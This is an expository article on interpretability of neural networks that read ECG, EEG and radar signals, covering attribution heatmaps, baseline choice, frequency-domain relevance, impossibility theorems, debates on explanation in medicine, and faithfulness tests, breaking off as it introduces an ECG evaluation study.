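# Interpretability of Neural Networks That Read ECG, EEG and Radar Signals

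## The signals, the networks and the meaning of interpretability

A neural network is a program that learns its calculation from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have trained such networks on signals that normally take a specialist to interpret: electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity; electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's; and radar echoes from vehicles, aircraft and people. Hospitals use ECGs and EEGs to diagnose and monitor patients, and armed forces use radar to find and identify objects at night or through cloud. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what a network computes from its input and why it produces a particular output.

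Networks that read ECG, EEG and radar signals score well on tests, but a doctor or radar operator cannot tell from the scores which features of the signal a network relied on, or whether those features will still be there with another hospital's machines or on different terrain. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects weak pumping of the heart from an ECG and measured an AUROC of 0.92 in 13,960 patients (*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*). AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* (Ryvlin, Beniczky and colleagues, 2026) gives AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for SCORE-AI, a network that sorts EEGs into normal and several kinds of abnormal. Shaya (2026) measured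 an accuracy of 99.1% on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles (*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*).

### What the signals record

An ECG uses electrodes on the chest and limbs to record small voltages as the heart beats. Each beat appears on the trace as a low bump called the P wave when the upper chambers activate, then a sharp spike called the QRS complex when the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate, then a broader T wave as the ventricles recover. The standard clinical recording lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, which show the same electrical events from twelve directions. Doctors measure heights, widths and intervals on it, such as the duration of the QRS complex. Much of the research uses PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 such recordings from 18,885 patients. *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues,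 2020) set the first benchmarks on it, covering 71 statements that a cardiologist might write about diagnosis, waveform shape or rhythm.

Electrodes on the scalp record an EEG, which reflects the synchronised activity of large numbers of neurons in the cortex. Each channel is a voltage difference between two points, and clinics usually place the electrodes according to the international 10-20 system. People who read EEGs describe the trace by frequency band: delta (below about 4 cycles per second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13), beta (13 to 30) and gamma (above 30). They also look for particular events, such as epileptiform discharges, which are brief, sharp waveforms that stand out from the background. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) says that a neurologist marks these discharges to confirm epilepsy, while a sleep technician scores the night in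 30-second pieces. Eye movements, muscle tension and bad electrode contacts also produce waveforms that stand out from the background, though they don't come from the brain. The archive of clinical EEGs described in *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) includes a separate set of recordings for training networks to tell these artifacts apart from the background.

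Radar sends out radio waves and records their echoes. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) collects echoes along a flight path and combines them into an image of the ground, as if one very long antenna had received them. Brightness in that image represents the strength of the echo and has little to do with colour or lighting. A flat metal plate looks bright when it faces the radar but may disappear from the image if it is turned a few degrees.

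Micro-Doppler analysis uses motion instead. An object approaching at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second produces a shift of 100 hertz, and their swinging arms and legs add shifts that rise and fall with each step. A rotor blade whose tip moves at 150 metres per second produces shifts of up to 10,000 hertz. Engineers plot these shifts against time as a spectrogram, and a network can then classify the pattern as a walker, a drone or a helicopter. There is little public defence evidence on networks of either kind, and it consists mostly of benchmark images. MSTAR, which two US military research bodies released in the late 1990s, has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years.

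### From ten seconds of ECG to a score

*Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a fairly small network that detects a left ventricular ejection fraction below 35%. This fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves at each beat. The network's input is a ten-second ECG with twelve leads, each sampled 250 times per second, which gives 12 × 2,500 = 30,000 numbers.

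This is a convolutional network, meaning that its early layers slide short learned templates, or filters, along the signal. For filter *j* at time *t*, a typical layer computes

$$h_j(t)=\max\Big(0,\; b_j+\sum_{c=1}^{12}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_{j,c,k}\,x_c(t+k)\Big)$$

where x_c(t) is the voltage on lead *c*, *K* is the length of the filter, and the weights *w* and offset *b* are numbers that the network learns. The result is large wherever the signal resembles the filter and zero where it does not. The next layer applies filters of its own to these results, and so on upward, so that a value in the first layer depends on a few hundredths of a second while a value in a late layer may depend on several beats. Near the end, the network condenses everything into one list of numbers, takes a weighted sum of the list and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

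The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers they hold for a given ECG are the network's representation of it. Nobody chooses what these numbers stand for. Training starts from random weights, compares the score for each ECG with the ejection fraction that a cardiologist obtained by ultrasound, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The network of Hughes and colleagues has 159,153 weights set this way. Anyone can print them out, along with every hidden value for every patient, but the numbers have no labels explaining what they stand for.

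Clinicians at the bedside may not even see the score. The device that Carter and colleagues tested compares its score with a fixed threshold and reports only whether the ejection fraction is likely to be 40% or less, because US device rules currently restrict such software to a categorical answer.

Other networks cut the signal into patches first. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes overnight recordings of brain, heart, muscle and breathing and divides each channel into one-second pieces. A small convolutional network turns each piece into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the part of the body the signal came from. A transformer then updates every token using a weighted mixture of the others. The weights depend on the recording, so a token for one second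 of EEG can carry information about what another electrode picked up minutes earlier. Small output networks, called heads, convert the final tokens into sleep stages or disease risks.

### Supervised networks and foundation models

The Stanford network and SCORE-AI are both supervised, meaning that they were trained on recordings that were each labelled with the correct answer. Seventeen experts labelled the 30,493 EEGs used to develop SCORE-AI. Labelling on that scale is expensive, and the resulting network performs only one task.

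Developers pretrain a foundation model on a large number of signals, usually without diagnostic labels, and then reuse its layers for many tasks. They choose a pretraining task whose correct answers come from the signal itself. In part of SleepFM-2's pretraining, for example, developers hide 55% of the tokens and train the network to reconstruct the missing signal. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) compared five pretraining tasks on up to 11 million ECGs. The best was contrastive predictive coding, in which the network receives the ECG up to some moment and must pick its true continuation from a set of decoys taken from the same recording. To apply a pretrained model, developers attach a new output head and train it on a modest number of labelled cases, with or without adjusting the pretrained layers.

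*ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) lists two of the largest ECG models: ECGFounder, trained on 10.77 million ECGs from 1.82 million patients, and HuBERT-ECG, trained on 9.1 million. ECGFounder fits the definition only loosely, because its developers used diagnostic statements as labels. The accuracy gain from self-supervised training can be small when labels are plentiful. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison in which a self-supervised model reached an AUROC of 0.926 for low ejection fraction, against 0.917 for its supervised counterpart, and the gap grew as the training set got smaller.

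For EEG the evidence is more mixed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, ran 30 foundation models, including LaBraM and EEGPT, on 57 tasks and found that they beat strong supervised networks on most. In *NeuroAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of 42 datasets, EEG models did not consistently beat general time-series models that had never been pretrained on EEG. These results are compatible because they compare EEG models with different kinds of model. But the NeuroAtlas result weakens the inference that a good score shows the model has learned something specific about brains.

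Radar models are smaller. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) reports that SARATR-X learned from about 180,000 SAR images, whereas DINOv3, a Meta model for ordinary photographs, learned from 1.7 billion. A successor, SARATR-X-v2, leads on twelve radar benchmarks in its developers' tests (Li, Song and colleagues, *SARATR-X-v2*, 2026).

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how a model organizes its information. Al-Masud and Strodthoff kept the architecture fixed and changed only the pretraining method. With contrastive predictive coding, the information changed progressively from layer to layer. With JEPA, which came a close second in accuracy, it stayed largely the same across layers.

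### Explanation, faithfulness and trust

An explanation is anything that a method or a developer offers to make a network's behaviour understandable. The most common kind for these signals is an attribution map, or heatmap, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one output. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Suppose a network has learned to detect illness by recognising the ECG machines of a cardiac ward, where most patients are ill. A heatmap that highlights the QRS complex would look plausible to a cardiologist but would be unfaithful. A faithful map might highlight electrical hum between the beats, and the cardiologist might well dismiss it as a fault in the method.

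Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system. Hospitals and armed forces need something narrower from their users, called appropriate reliance, which means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the study by Carter and colleagues, where 7.9% of patients had a low ejection fraction, the device's negative results were correct 98.4% of the time and its positive results 30.5%. A doctor could sensibly rely on the negatives without an explanation. An explanation would be useful if it helped the doctor tell true positives from false ones, but one that only raised confidence in all the positives would do harm.

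Understanding a network's representation takes more than explaining single outputs with heatmaps. Let h(x) be the list of hidden values for signal *x*, and let g be the head that turns the list into a score. A heatmap explains g(h(x)) for one patient and one diagnosis, whereas understanding the representation means knowing what h encodes across all patients, including information that g ignores but another head may use. This difference matters in practice for foundation models, because many heads share one h. Duan (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, points out that a shared representation can pass recording artifacts, demographic confounding or shortcuts (cues that predict the label in the collected data but are not what the model is meant to detect) to every model built on it. The six ECG foundation models in Duan's benchmark each hold 768 numbers per layer. Interpreting these numbers requires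 tools other than heatmaps, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite them as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary.

Hughes and colleagues did not understand the features their network used, so they could not explain why it did worse on outside data. It scored 0.94 on Stanford patients, 0.88 at Columbia and 0.74 in the UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy volunteers. For each outside site, they tried eight ways of preparing the signals and reported the best score. They suspected that the UK Biobank's ECG machines processed the waveform slightly differently, but could not find the difference by eye. The scores of simple models built from named measurements fell much less.

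### Why these signals are harder to check than photographs

Anyone can see a problem when a network labels a photograph "dog" and a heatmap highlights the grass, but few people can make that judgement about an EEG. Ryvlin and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.6 neurologists per million people in sub-Saharan Africa, with none in ten countries. Strodthoff and colleagues note that ECGs are hard to read even for cardiologists, and harder for general practitioners and emergency doctors. Experts also disagree with one another, so some of the answers one would use to check an explanation are in dispute. On a test set of 100 EEGs that eleven specialists read independently, SCORE-AI matched their consensus about as well as they matched each other.

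The evidence may also have no specific location in the signal. Heart rate, for example, depends on the spacing between beats, so no single beat contains it. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* sorts the features that EEG researchers have defined over decades into six families: the shape of the waveform over time, spectral power, the rise and fall of rhythms, signal complexity, coupling between frequencies, and relations between channels. A correlation between two electrodes is much harder to circle on the trace than a discharge, and a heatmap that scores points in time has no obvious way to display one.

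SAR images are easy to misread because they look like photographs. The waves returning from the many small reflectors within one pixel interfere and produce a grain called speckle. Li and colleagues model the measured brightness of a pixel as x = s·n, where *s* is the true reflectivity and *n* is a random factor with mean 1 and variance 1/L, *L* being the number of independent looks that the processor averages. For a single look, the random variation is as large as the signal. Speckle changes from one pass to the next over identical ground, so a heatmap that highlights a bright pixel may be highlighting noise. SARATR-X-v2 is therefore pretrained to predict edges and contrasts measured over neighbourhoods of six sizes, because speckle disturbs these far less than it disturbs raw pixels.

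Viewing angle matters just as much. Shaya trained networks to tell 40 civilian vehicles apart at some depression angles (how steeply the radar points down) and tested them at others, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45, whereas a person would recognise a photograph of the same vehicle from any of these angles.

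Interpretation is hardest when the target has no agreed visible sign in the signal. Low ejection fraction is the standard example. Doctors diagnose it with an ultrasound scan, but networks can also detect it from an ECG. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a meta-analysis, pools five external tests of ECG networks for low ejection fraction, with 101,875 patients, and finds an AUROC of 0.89. Pierre Elias, a developer of the ECG network EchoNext, recalls in Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* that medical schools taught that an ECG could not reveal structural heart disease at all.

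Doctors can detect some of what these networks find. Cardiologists scored 64% against EchoNext's 77% when both looked for structural heart disease in 3,200 ECGs, TechTarget reported. Hughes and colleagues reached 0.86 for low ejection fraction with a weighted sum of five ordinary measurements: the height of the T wave in one lead, the duration and depth of the QRS complex in another, the heart rate, and the QT interval (from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave) corrected for heart rate. Adding hundreds more automated measurements brought a conventional model to 0.92, statistically level with the network. So a good part of what the network detects probably overlaps with things doctors already measure, but they have no accepted rule for which combination means a weak heart.

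Without such a rule, it is hard to say what would count as a wrong explanation. In *A Screening Method for Determining Left Ventricular Systolic Function*, a sensitivity map for one low-ejection-fraction network highlighted the QRS complex, which fits two of the five measurements. A map highlighting the T wave would also have fitted, and one covering the whole beat could have been made to fit. The network's mistakes are ambiguous too. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* reports that patients whom a network flagged despite a normal ultrasound were more likely to develop a weak ventricle later. Some of these false alarms may be early detections, but a cardiologist looking at the trace has no established sign for telling which.

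## What theory says an explanation can establish

A wrong heatmap can look as convincing as a right one, and for most of these signals nobody has the right one to compare it with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, faced this problem when they tried to test attribution methods. They could not tell whether a strange result came from the network, the method, or the altered inputs used in the test. Instead, they wrote down properties that any attribution method should have and looked for a method that has them. Work of this kind has clarified what each type of heatmap measures and has produced proofs that some of the questions people use heatmaps to answer can't be answered that way.

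### Six ways to score an input

Let F(x) be a network's score for one diagnosis and let x_1 to x_n be the numbers in the input, such as the 30,000 voltages of a ten-second ECG. An attribution method gives each x_i a score a_i. The simplest method takes the gradient,

$$a_i=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

which is how fast the network's score changes when x_i changes by a tiny amount. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and many later methods began as attempts to clean them up, as Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts. They also have a blind spot. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and x gets no credit for the rise. A network that is already certain of a diagnosis because of a very wide QRS complex could give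 the QRS complex no credit for the same reason.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value itself, as a rough estimate of what the whole value contributed:

$$a_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, prove that these scores add up exactly to F(x) in a network whose units output either zero or a weighted sum with no offset. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ, so F(λx) = λF(x). Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives the result. Real networks have offsets, and for those Gupta and Arora found only an approximate relationship. The blind spot remains, because an input with zero slope scores zero whatever its value.

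Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input and multiplies by the distance that x_i moved:

$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 points along the line are usually enough.

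Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the network's score when the inputs in a set S keep their actual values and all others take baseline values. Then

$$a_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all n inputs. This is the average change in the score when x_i switches from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every order in which the inputs could switch. The number of sets doubles with each added input, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 20 inputs. Anyone applying the method to an ECG has to sample random orders or treat whole segments of the trace as single inputs.

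Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. Each unit *j* divides its relevance R_j among the units *i* that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here z_ij is usually the activation of unit *i* times the weight connecting it to *j*. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Because the rule depends on a network's internal structure, two networks that give identical outputs for every possible input can get different maps, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a defect.

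Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops at a late convolutional layer. For a signal, with A_k(t) the output of filter *k* at time step *t* and Z the number of time steps, it computes

$$L(t)=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k A_k(t)\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_t\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_k(t)}$$

Grad-CAM weights each filter's output by the filter's average gradient, adds the weighted outputs and keeps only the positive values, which count as evidence for the class. The resulting map has the same resolution as the layer, which was 14 × 14 cells in the image networks of Selvaraju and colleagues. If the last layer of an ECG network has 20 time steps for ten seconds of signal, each step covers half a second, several times the length of a QRS complex. Grad-CAM is nonetheless the most popular method for ECG networks, according to *Explaining Deep Learning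 for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024).

Mathematics alone does not establish which of the six methods is best. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, give equal credit to interchangeable inputs, give none to irrelevant inputs, and add up correctly when two scoring functions are added. Integrated gradients is also unique under certain conditions, though the original proof failed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples and supplies corrected versions. The two methods can disagree even on a function as simple as the minimum of two numbers. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because it is the smaller number and so determines the result, while Shapley values divide the credit equally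 between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

### What counts as absent

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. For example, the function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ has a score of 2 at the input (2, 1). Starting from the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients follows the line (2α, α). The slope for x₁ is x₂, which averages ½ along the line, and multiplying by the change of 2 in x₁ gives an attribution of 1. The slope for x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and multiplying by the change of 1 in x₂ also gives 1. Shapley values also assign 1 to each input. The first input switched from its baseline value to its actual value adds nothing, because the product is still zero, and the second adds 2, so each input averages 1 over the two possible orders.

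If we start from (1, 1), the second input is already at its final value and gets nothing, so the first gets the whole rise from 1 to 2.

| Method | Baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | none | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

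Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that neither baseline gives a wrong answer, because each compares the input with something different. So nobody can interpret such a heatmap without knowing its baseline.

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, which at least contains no objects. Zero is not a natural baseline for voltage signals. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) point out in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* that no heart condition produces an ECG whose samples are all zero. On an EEG channel, zero means that two points on the scalp are at the same voltage, which happens many times a second in a healthy person.

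Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives any sample that is already at zero an attribution of zero, however much the network depends on it, because the method multiplies by x_i − x′_i. In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, the P wave is missing. A network could detect the disorder from the nearly flat stretch where the P wave should be, and the heatmap would leave that stretch almost blank. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where the absence of normal contractions indicates disease.

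Getnet and colleagues use the same person's resting ECG as the baseline. They shift this baseline in time until it best matches the ECG they want to explain, since a misaligned beat produces large differences that have nothing to do with the heart. With the aligned baseline, the P and T waves scored highest in their network for recognising physical exertion. Shifting can't correct for differences in heart rate. If the resting heart beats 60 times a minute and the active one 75 times, aligning the first beats leaves the second ones 0.2 seconds apart.

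Geiger and colleagues instead generate a baseline that is a healthy version of the patient's own recording, as similar to the original as possible. They prove that a perfect version of this baseline would confine all credit to the diseased parts, because credit is zero wherever the baseline and input agree. The same property can hide a network's reliance on something irrelevant to the disease. If a network relies on electrical hum from one ward's machines and the generated recording keeps the hum, the hum gets no credit and the map looks medically sensible. The only warning is that the scores in the map add up to very little, because the network still gives the healthy version a high score.

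In radar images, an all-black baseline isn't neutral. A black pixel in a SAR image means that no echo came back, and a vehicle casts a shadow of such pixels on the side away from the radar, so the shape of the black area is evidence about the vehicle. Engineers also often convert brightness to decibels, a logarithmic scale on which zero means "equal to the reference level" and the absence of an echo has no finite value. Filling the vehicle's outline with speckle from the surrounding ground is more realistic, but the map then depends on the random speckle, and one would have to average over many fillings.

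This dependence on the baseline can be useful when someone has a specific question. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) compares three baselines for a network that looks for damage in pressure sensor readings. One is constant zero. Another removes each sensor's average level but keeps its fluctuations, so only the level can receive credit. The third does the reverse, so only the fluctuations can receive credit. An engineer who wants to know whether the network uses levels or fluctuations could compare the attribution maps from the last two baselines. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews studies of brain data and finds that a zero baseline is unreliable and that the right choice depends on the task.

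### Time and frequency

Even with a sensible baseline, a map over time may be the wrong kind of map. Take one second of EEG, sampled 250 times, that consists of a pure 10 Hz wave, x_t = cos(2π·10t/250). One simple network multiplies the signal by a matching 10 Hz template and adds up the products. It responds to 10 Hz and nothing else. Another adds up the squares of all the samples, so it measures total power and ignores frequency. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives sample *t* the same credit in both cases:

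$$a_t=\cos^2\Big(\frac{2\pi\cdot 10\,t}{250}\Big)$$

Both heatmaps show twenty identical bumps spread evenly over the second, and both total 125. But if the wave changes to 12 Hz, the first network's score drops to zero while the second's stays at 125. The time map can't show this difference because no single peak or trough determines a wave's frequency.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, solve this without retraining the network. They place two extra steps in front of it: a Fourier transform, which rewrites the signal as a sum of waves, and the inverse transform, which turns the waves back into the original signal. The network receives exactly what it did before, so its output can't change, but relevance can now flow back one step further. Write the signal of N samples as

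$$x_t=\sum_k r_k\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi kt}{N}-\varphi_k\Big)$$

where r_k is the strength of wave *k* and φ_k its phase. Each wave takes a share of the relevance R_t of every sample in proportion to its contribution to that sample, which is the LRP rule again:

$$R_k=\sum_t\frac{r_k\cos(2\pi kt/N-\varphi_k)}{x_t}\,R_t$$

For the pure 10 Hz wave, both networks' relevance falls entirely at 10 Hz, since the signal contains no other frequency. If the signal also contains a 25 Hz wave of equal strength, the template network's relevance stays at 10 Hz, while the power network's splits evenly between the two frequencies.

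Vielhaben and colleagues tested the idea on artificial signals in which they had planted the frequencies that determined the answer. The ratio of relevance on the planted frequencies to all positive relevance was 0.94 with little noise and 0.80 with heavy noise. They then applied it to an ECG network that sorts single heartbeats into five classes with 95.3% accuracy. For a typical normal beat, the time map highlighted the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope. But the frequency map put much of the relevance at frequency zero, which is the average of the signal, and this was the single most relevant component for 44.3% of test beats. They conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, which is probably right. However, the average may carry some legitimate information, because the researchers who prepared the data had padded every beat to a fixed length, so the average depends partly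 on how long the beat lasted.

Frequency maps, by contrast, don't show when anything happened. Cutting the signal into short windows and transforming each one gives a map over both time and frequency, but short windows blur the frequencies. In the artificial test, the ratio of 0.94 fell to 0.80 with windows half as long as the signal and to 0.36 with windows a tenth as long. A heatmap for a micro-Doppler spectrogram already has a frequency axis, but it has the same trade-off between time and frequency resolution. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes the limits of two later methods. FreqRISE, which masks parts of the spectrum at random, needs many runs and often gives noisy maps. FLEXtime learns which frequency bands matter but not when, so it suits signals whose character stays constant. None of these methods shows a relationship between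 channels.

### Impossibility results

For a large family of attribution methods, the sign of a T wave's attribution can be no better than guessing when a cardiologist wants to know whether a slightly taller T wave would raise or lower a patient's score. This follows from a proof by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*.

The result assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two networks are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions. The result also assumes that the class of possible networks is moderately rich, so that a network can behave one way near the patient's ECG and another way further off. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the attributions to decide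 between two claims about the network's behaviour near the input does no better than a coin toss in the worst case, because its rate of correct yeses and its rate of correct noes add up to no more than 1.

An example with a single input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input's value be 2. Between these points, one network's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the input to receive a credit of 1 in both cases, even though increasing it further would raise the first score and lower the second. Linearity makes it possible to construct the same ambiguity for any one input of a network with many.

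The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and which gives the right direction for small enough changes but not for larger ones. It also doesn't rule out attributions for linear models, where the credit is the weight times the distance from the baseline and the sign of the weight is easy to recover. A particular trained network might also be well behaved between baseline and input, but the heatmap can't establish that. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead stating the question exactly and then running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. The cardiologist would make the T wave taller by a stated amount and look at the new score. The hard part is then making an altered ECG that a real heart could have produced.

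In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and rank every input all at once. Equally accurate models can use correlated inputs interchangeably, so retraining a model from a different random start can reverse the order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Those datasets are tables of measurements, not raw signals, but a twelve-lead ECG is an extreme case of correlation because four of its leads are exact arithmetic combinations of two others. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable ranking, but that ranking has ties and no longer describes the individual model a hospital uses.

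Even an accurate attribution can mislead someone who takes "the network used this" to mean "this is a sign of disease". For example, an EEG network might take one channel that contains brain activity plus eye blinks and subtract another that contains only the blinks. The blink channel correctly receives a large attribution because the subtraction depends on it, but on its own it holds no information about the brain.

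### Whether medicine needs explanations at all

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that people should build models they can follow from the start instead of explaining a network after training it. She reasoned that an explanation that agreed with the network on every input would make the network unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and users don't know which. Heatmaps, she argued, show which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost alike. She denied that models people can follow are usually less accurate.

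This argument works best against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "this ECG network relies heavily on the average voltage", can be true while leaving most of the computation unexplained, and a developer can still check it and fix the problem. Rudin's remedy also requires features that people can name. For low ejection fraction, Hughes and colleagues' simple models used named measurements and came close to the network's performance, which supports her position, but a model built on hundreds of automated measurements is also hard to follow.

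Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), object to using explanations to reassure a doctor about one patient. A heatmap marks a region, but the doctor has to supply the reason it matters, and people tend to supply one that fits what they already believe. The explanation also has its own error rate, which usually nobody has measured. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions, but she finds current methods unreliable for that. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation instead and keep explanations for developers looking for faults across many patients. Wagner and colleagues do roughly that with ECGs. They average heatmaps over groups of patients and explicitly leave aside whether a single map helps a doctor.

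But validation doesn't show a doctor which outputs to reject. When most positive results are false alarms, as with the device that Carter and colleagues tested, the doctor still has to decide about the individual patient, and will form some theory of why the device raised the alarm whether or not it provides an explanation. A defender of explanations can reply that researchers should measure the unmeasured errors, for instance with the kind of randomisation test that Chaszczewicz reviews, and test whether doctors decide better with the explanation than without it. Anyone who gives this reply accepts that a heatmap deserves no trust until someone has done so.

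The philosopher Alex John London goes further and questions whether doctors need to understand the system at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody fully understands why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Medicine has also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was persuasive, and some turned out to be useless or harmful. In his view, doctors need good evidence that a system is accurate for a defined task in a defined setting, and insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate system.

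The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, whereas a network's input changes with the recording machine, the electrodes and the patients. The network of Hughes and colleagues lost much of its accuracy on outside patients for some unexplained reason of this kind. London could answer that validation exposed the drop and that no heatmap had predicted it, and he would be right on the published evidence. His position therefore depends on repeating the validation whenever the setting changes. A hospital can do this by sending a sample of patients for ultrasound and comparing the results with the network's output.

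Armed forces often can't verify a model's accuracy empirically, which is London's substitute for understanding how it works. A radar operator may never learn what an unidentified echo was, and an opponent can alter a vehicle or bring in a new one for which no labelled images exist. Verification is therefore much harder in defence than in medicine, but that doesn't make the available explanations more reliable.

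## Tests of whether heatmaps reflect the network

Researchers who publish heatmaps of heart data seldom test them. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 studies that had applied explanation methods to ECGs, heart scans or patient records by August 2023. Of these, 43% did not evaluate the explanations, 37% compared them with earlier literature, 11% asked clinicians, and 11% used a statistical or computational test. Only one study reported explanations that contradicted earlier findings. This agreement would be stronger evidence if researchers had chosen the literature beforehand. Salih and colleagues warn that researchers can look for papers that match their maps and ignore the ones that don't.

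Computational tests can check whether a heatmap reflects the network. One compares the maps that different methods produce for the same network. Another compares maps from retrained copies of a network. A third replaces the network's weights with random numbers to see whether the map changes. A fourth alters the signal samples that the map scores highest to see whether the network's performance drops.

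In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran all four tests on ECG networks. They used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht to train networks to recognise nine diagnoses: normal (sinus) rhythm, slow and fast sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, first-degree AV block (slow conduction from the upper to the lower chambers), left and right bundle branch block (slow conduction within the ventricles), low QRS voltage, and a thickened left ventricle. Each network detects one diagnosis, and they trained ten per diagnosis from different random starting weights, for a total of 90. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They then applied 12 attribution methods, producing more than 1.5 million maps.

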